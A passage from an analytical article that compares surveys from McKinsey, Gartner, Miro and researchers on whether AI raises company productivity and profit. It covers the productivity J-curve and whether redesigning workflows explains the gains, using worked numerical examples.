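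The 0.6% is higher than the 0.29% from the four-country survey, even though it covers one year instead of three. The difference may come from the questions. The financial executives could choose an increase of 1% to 5%, which the researchers counted as about 3%. The researchers also left out executives who were unsure, which raised the average if AI had done less for their companies.

### Faster decisions and the obstacles to using AI

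More than half of Miro's respondents said AI had not improved decision-making, and Dave Ross of Miro called decisions the real bottleneck. The financial executives were more positive. They expected decision speed and accuracy to improve by a little over 3% in 2026, the largest gain among the eleven outcomes they rated. For 2025, they reported improvements of 1.6% at large companies and 2.1% at smaller ones.

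The two surveys may not conflict. An average of 3% could come from half the companies improving by 6% and the other half not improving. The question also combined speed with accuracy, so an executive who got the same decisions sooner could report an improvement.

A better test of Ross's claim is whether companies that used AI to improve decisions earned more. Baslandze and colleagues asked companies that had invested in AI why they did so, and compared their calculated gains in revenue per employee. The table shows how much more a company gained in percentage points if it rated a reason as very or extremely important:

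| Reason for investing in AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or improving products | 0.8 more | 1.2 more |
| Reaching or serving customers | 0.8 more | 1.1 more |
| Producing more efficiently | No clear difference | 1.0 more |
| Reducing labor costs | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Improving decisions and management | No clear difference | No clear difference |
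| Developing the workforce | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Companies that concentrated on decisions did not gain more than the rest, though one would expect them to if decisions were the main bottleneck. But a company may have bought AI to improve its decisions and failed to improve them, in which case the comparison can't show what better decisions are worth. The comparison also covers only about 360 companies, and their reasons for buying AI and their industries together account for 6% of the variation in 2025 gains.

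The executives' list of obstacles also differs from Miro's. Companies that had not invested in AI in 2025 cited immature technology or uncertainty about what it could do, untrained staff, and privacy concerns. Privacy overlaps with Miro's concern about governance, but scattered tools were not among the main reasons. However, these companies were explaining why they had not started, and a company may discover that its tools don't share data only when it tries to use AI across several of them.

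### Where Gartner's 3% comes from

News reports in late October 2026 cited a much bleaker figure from Gartner, 3%, but disagreed on what it measured. Kelly (2026), in *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*, describes it in the headline as the share of companies that "have recorded cost savings with AI", but in the summary as the share that achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) describes it as the share that met both productivity and savings goals, and TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) describes it as the share that exceeded their savings targets.

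A company that aimed to save $1 million but saved $900,000 would count as a success under Kelly's headline and a failure under all the others. Under TechSpot's headline, it would count as a failure even if it saved exactly $1 million.

Gibson (2026), in *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI*, reports that 97% of organizations cannot achieve their desired cost savings "through productivity alone". This claim is much narrower than the headlines suggest, because it does not cover a company that saved money by canceling an outside contract or one that used the freed time to win more business.

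TechSpot attributes the 3% figure to Gartner's HR Symposium in Orlando but does not give the question or the sample. Without those, the figure is best read as evidence that companies set savings targets they could not meet. Their boards may have expected too much. Gibson reports that three quarters of board members expect AI to deliver productivity and cost savings, and that 38% of companies are over budget on AI.

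Gartner concludes that companies should stop looking for savings and use AI for things they couldn't do before. According to TechSpot, only 21% of the time that AI freed went toward more innovative work, and 78% of 297 chief HR officers said their leaders did not agree on where AI creates value. Companies without that agreement will struggle to decide how their staff should use the freed time.

### Where Fortune's 37% comes from

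Loran (2026) writes in a Fortune guest commentary, *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, that only 37% of companies see the gain in profit. Both percentages come from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

Both figures differ slightly from the headline. The 80% is a share of respondents who use AI in their jobs. About 72% of those respondents held senior posts, so the figure mostly describes senior staff. The 37% is the share of people, not companies, who said AI had made some contribution to their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes).

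Loran concludes that nearly two thirds of organizations have gained none of the value from AI. But Tinkoff and colleagues found that respondents who reported no effect on EBIT still saw financial benefits in particular departments. About four in ten of those using AI in supply chain management said it had lowered costs in the past year.

Four surveys have now produced four very different answers:

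| Survey | Sign of a gain | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI changed sales per employee in the past three years | 11% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI contributed something to EBIT | 37% |
| PwC's survey of 4,454 chief executives, as reported by TechSpot | AI brought lower costs or higher revenue | At most 44% |
| Gartner, as reported by Gibson | Desired cost savings through productivity alone | 3% |

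Much of the spread comes from differences between the questions. A small saving affects profit far more than it affects sales per employee. Suppose the company with $20 million in revenue has costs of $18 million and earns $2 million. If AI cuts its costs by 0.5%, or $90,000, its profit rises by 4.5% while its sales per employee stay the same. An executive there could truthfully tell McKinsey that AI had raised EBIT and tell the central bank that it had not changed sales per employee.

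McKinsey also found that only 6% of respondents both attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and said its value was significant. For the example company, 5% of EBIT is $100,000. If it spends $9 million a year on staff and AI saves 2% of their time, the saved time is worth $180,000. If companies like this one routinely turned saved time into money, far more than 6% of respondents should have been able to attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI.

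McKinsey's survey is also the best evidence that the gains have stalled, because it measured them in both 2025 and 2026. The share of AI-using organizations that are scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, but the share of respondents who saw an effect on EBIT stayed about the same, as did the 6%. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in who answered probably doesn't explain it. Existing gains could still have grown without changing either share, for example from 1% of EBIT to 3%.

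### Company accounts and the wider economy

Company accounts don't rely on people's impressions. Yotzov and colleagues matched British executives' answers to their companies' accounts and found that companies were more likely to use AI if they were more productive or if their productivity had grown faster in 2025. These links don't show whether using AI made the companies more productive.

AI may have caused some of that growth. But highly productive companies tend to be larger and pay better, and they can more easily afford new technology. A fair comparison would need companies that were equally productive and growing equally fast before some of them adopted AI.

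A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Yotzov and colleagues cite, examined workers and workplaces and found that AI chatbots had not noticeably changed earnings or employment by 2024. This rules out a large early upheaval in Danish jobs, but it is weaker evidence about productivity, because a workplace can produce more without hiring, firing or paying anyone more.

National productivity figures are unlikely to settle the matter soon. A gain of 0.29% over three years is about 0.1% a year, and ordinary changes in the economy move productivity by more than that. Forecasts of AI's future effect differ enormously, as the estimates that Yotzov and colleagues collected show when converted to annual rates:

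| Forecast | Total gain | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | At most 0.66% over ten years | 0.07% |
| Misch and colleagues, Europe | 1.1% over five years | 0.2% |
| Executives in the four-country survey | 1.4% over three years | 0.5% |
| Briggs and Kodnani, United States | 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years | 1.5% |

The forecasts measure slightly different things. Two of them, one by Acemoglu and one by Misch and colleagues, estimate total factor productivity, which is output that extra labor and equipment can't explain. The other two concern output or sales per worker. All four predate the AI agents of 2026, so the lowest may already be too low. But the predicted gains in worker productivity over ten years range from less than 1% to about 16%, and a company deciding how much to spend on reorganizing needs to know which forecast is closer to right.

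### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The statistics improved in the late 1990s, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later proposed the productivity J-curve to explain such delays. A company has to invest in new processes and skills before a general-purpose technology makes it more productive. That investment immediately takes up working time that produces nothing to sell, and the benefit comes later.

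The company with revenue of $200,000 per employee might go through three stages:

| | Working time spent on redesign and training | Extra output in the remaining time | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4% | 2% | $195,840 |
| Year 2 | 3% | 4% | $201,760 |
| Year 3 | None | 8% | $216,000 |

Productivity falls by 2% before it rises by 8%, so its graph looks like a J. The company did better in the first year than its revenue suggested, because it was also building a better process. Standard accounts leave out most of the value of that work. If the company's accountants had valued it at $8,000 per employee, first-year output would have been $203,840 per employee, or 2% more than before AI.

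Building a better process can also take longer than building the software. Loran, who has worked at Google, describes helping a large aviation company develop a program that planned crews, aircraft and passengers together. Controllers accepted about half of its recommendations at first and almost all of them after 18 months. To accept each one, they had to doubt judgment they had built a career on. Even then, the company struggled to expand the program to its whole network.

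The early survey results fit a J-curve, in which companies spend money on AI and see little return before the gains arrive. They would also fit a technology that never pays off. An executive who expects a J-curve can explain away any disappointing year, so the idea is useful only with a prediction of when the gains should arrive.

### How to tell a delay from a failure

Companies can expect the later gains of a J-curve only if they are making the investment that produces them. A company that bought chatbot subscriptions and changed nothing else has no new process that could raise output in year three.

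Baslandze and colleagues found that most AI spending goes to running costs such as subscriptions, services and training. The median company with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $357 per employee in 2026, and the median larger company $258. At $40 an hour, $357 pays for about nine hours of an employee's time. These figures leave out the time staff spend changing processes, which could be the larger part of the investment. But McKinsey's survey suggests that most companies have not changed their processes much either. Outside the top 6%, only a quarter of respondents said their organization had fundamentally redesigned workflows.

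Low spending also makes the cost of AI easier to recover. In the 1990s companies had to buy computers and software before they gained anything, whereas AI is available by subscription. About ten minutes of useful time a week is enough to recover $357 over a year. Companies may therefore see small gains quickly, without the initial dip of a J-curve, but large gains only if they reorganize.

If the benefits of AI take three years to appear, companies that redesigned their work in 2023 should now be gaining more than similar companies that started in 2025. If they aren't, the delay becomes a less convincing explanation each year. Averages across all companies can't show whether early adopters are ahead, because many companies began only recently. The share of British companies using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025.

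A third check is whether forecasts come true. The gains that financial executives perceived for 2025 closely match the gains in revenue per employee they expected for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues see this as a sign that revenue gains lag. But the executives reported both on the same questionnaire, so the match is evidence that they expect a delay. Only a new survey can show whether revenue per employee rose as they predicted.

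AI has led to workforce reductions less often than executives predicted. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but Tinkoff and colleagues report that only 14% saw a reduction. An even larger share, 39%, expect one in the coming year.

Employees expect smaller productivity gains from AI than executives do. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 employees in the United States, who expected AI to raise sales per worker at their companies by 0.9% over three years, while American executives predicted 2.3%. The researchers plan to repeat the executive surveys twice a year. If the reported gain is still around 0.3% in early 2029 and executives still predict large gains over the next three years, a failure to turn AI use into results would be the better explanation.

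### What sets the companies that gain apart

Andrey Khusid, Miro's chief executive, advises companies to redesign their workflows for AI, and McKinsey's survey gives this advice its strongest support. Among the 92 respondents in the top 6%, nearly three quarters said their organization had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429.

The same numbers look different from the point of view of a company deciding whether to redesign. They work out roughly as follows:

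| | In the top group | Not in the top group | Share in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned workflows | 68 | 357 | 16% |
| Did not redesign | 24 | 1,072 | 2% |

Respondents whose organization had redesigned its workflows were about seven times as likely to be in the top group, but 84% of these respondents were not in it.

Reorganizing may not have caused the higher profits, either. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the top group was also about twice as likely to have senior leaders committed to AI and to have processes for measuring its effects, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of its technology budget on AI. Any of these could have raised profits. Respondents also decided how much profit to attribute to AI, and someone who has just led a difficult reorganization has a reason to believe it worked. McKinsey has an interest in the finding too, because it sells advice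 on such reorganizations.

The top group more often had a common structure that organizes data from separate sources and records how the pieces are linked. This gives some support to Miro's emphasis on scattered information, although such a structure is closer to connecting a company's databases than to giving its teams a shared canvas. The same doubts about cause and effect apply here.

Gartner's findings are similar to McKinsey's. In a survey of 1,973 managers, Gartner (2025) found that business units that redesigned work were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that only supplied AI and encouraged people to use it. Redesign may not explain the difference, because units that were already growing quickly may have had more money and more reason to redesign, and modest goals are easier to exceed. Gartner analyst Fareen Mehrzai says that in procurement, the function that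 buys a company's supplies, gains "remain confined to the individual level" unless companies redesign roles and processes (Gartner, 2026). Gartner, like McKinsey, advises companies on such changes.

The two surveys with detailed questions about goals also link better results with using AI for growth, which Miro hardly mentions. Most of McKinsey's top group used AI to pursue growth or innovation as well as efficiency. The financial executives' companies gained more if they used AI for new products or to reach customers. A product that customers want brings in revenue directly, without anyone having to find a use for saved time. Companies with good products and growing markets may also be freer to pursue growth, while struggling ones turn to AI to cut costs.

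Incentives can block a gain even when information is shared and the better process is obvious. At the drinks company Diageo, Loran and colleagues combined sales, advertising and weather data to find the best uses for marketing money. When Ireland's rugby team won, advertising Guinness on television paid off better than the original plan. But moving money between countries changed which manager hit a target and earned a bonus, so the company often left it where it was. With a shared workspace, every manager could have seen the same analysis, but that would not have given any of them a reason to hand over the budget.

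To test Khusid's claim properly, researchers would have to separate the value of redesign from the value of AI, because a better process can help a company that has no AI at all. They could randomly divide similar teams into four groups and compare their output, with 100 as the level for teams that get neither:

| | Old process | Redesigned process |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 106 |
| With AI | 102 | 112 |

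In this example, AI adds two units under the old process and six under the new one, so redesign triples AI's contribution and Khusid is right. If the last figure were 108, AI would add two units under either process. The company should still redesign, but it could have done so years ago, and the benefit would have little to do with AI. Surveys that compare AI-using companies with new and old processes cover only the bottom row, where redesign helps under both explanations.
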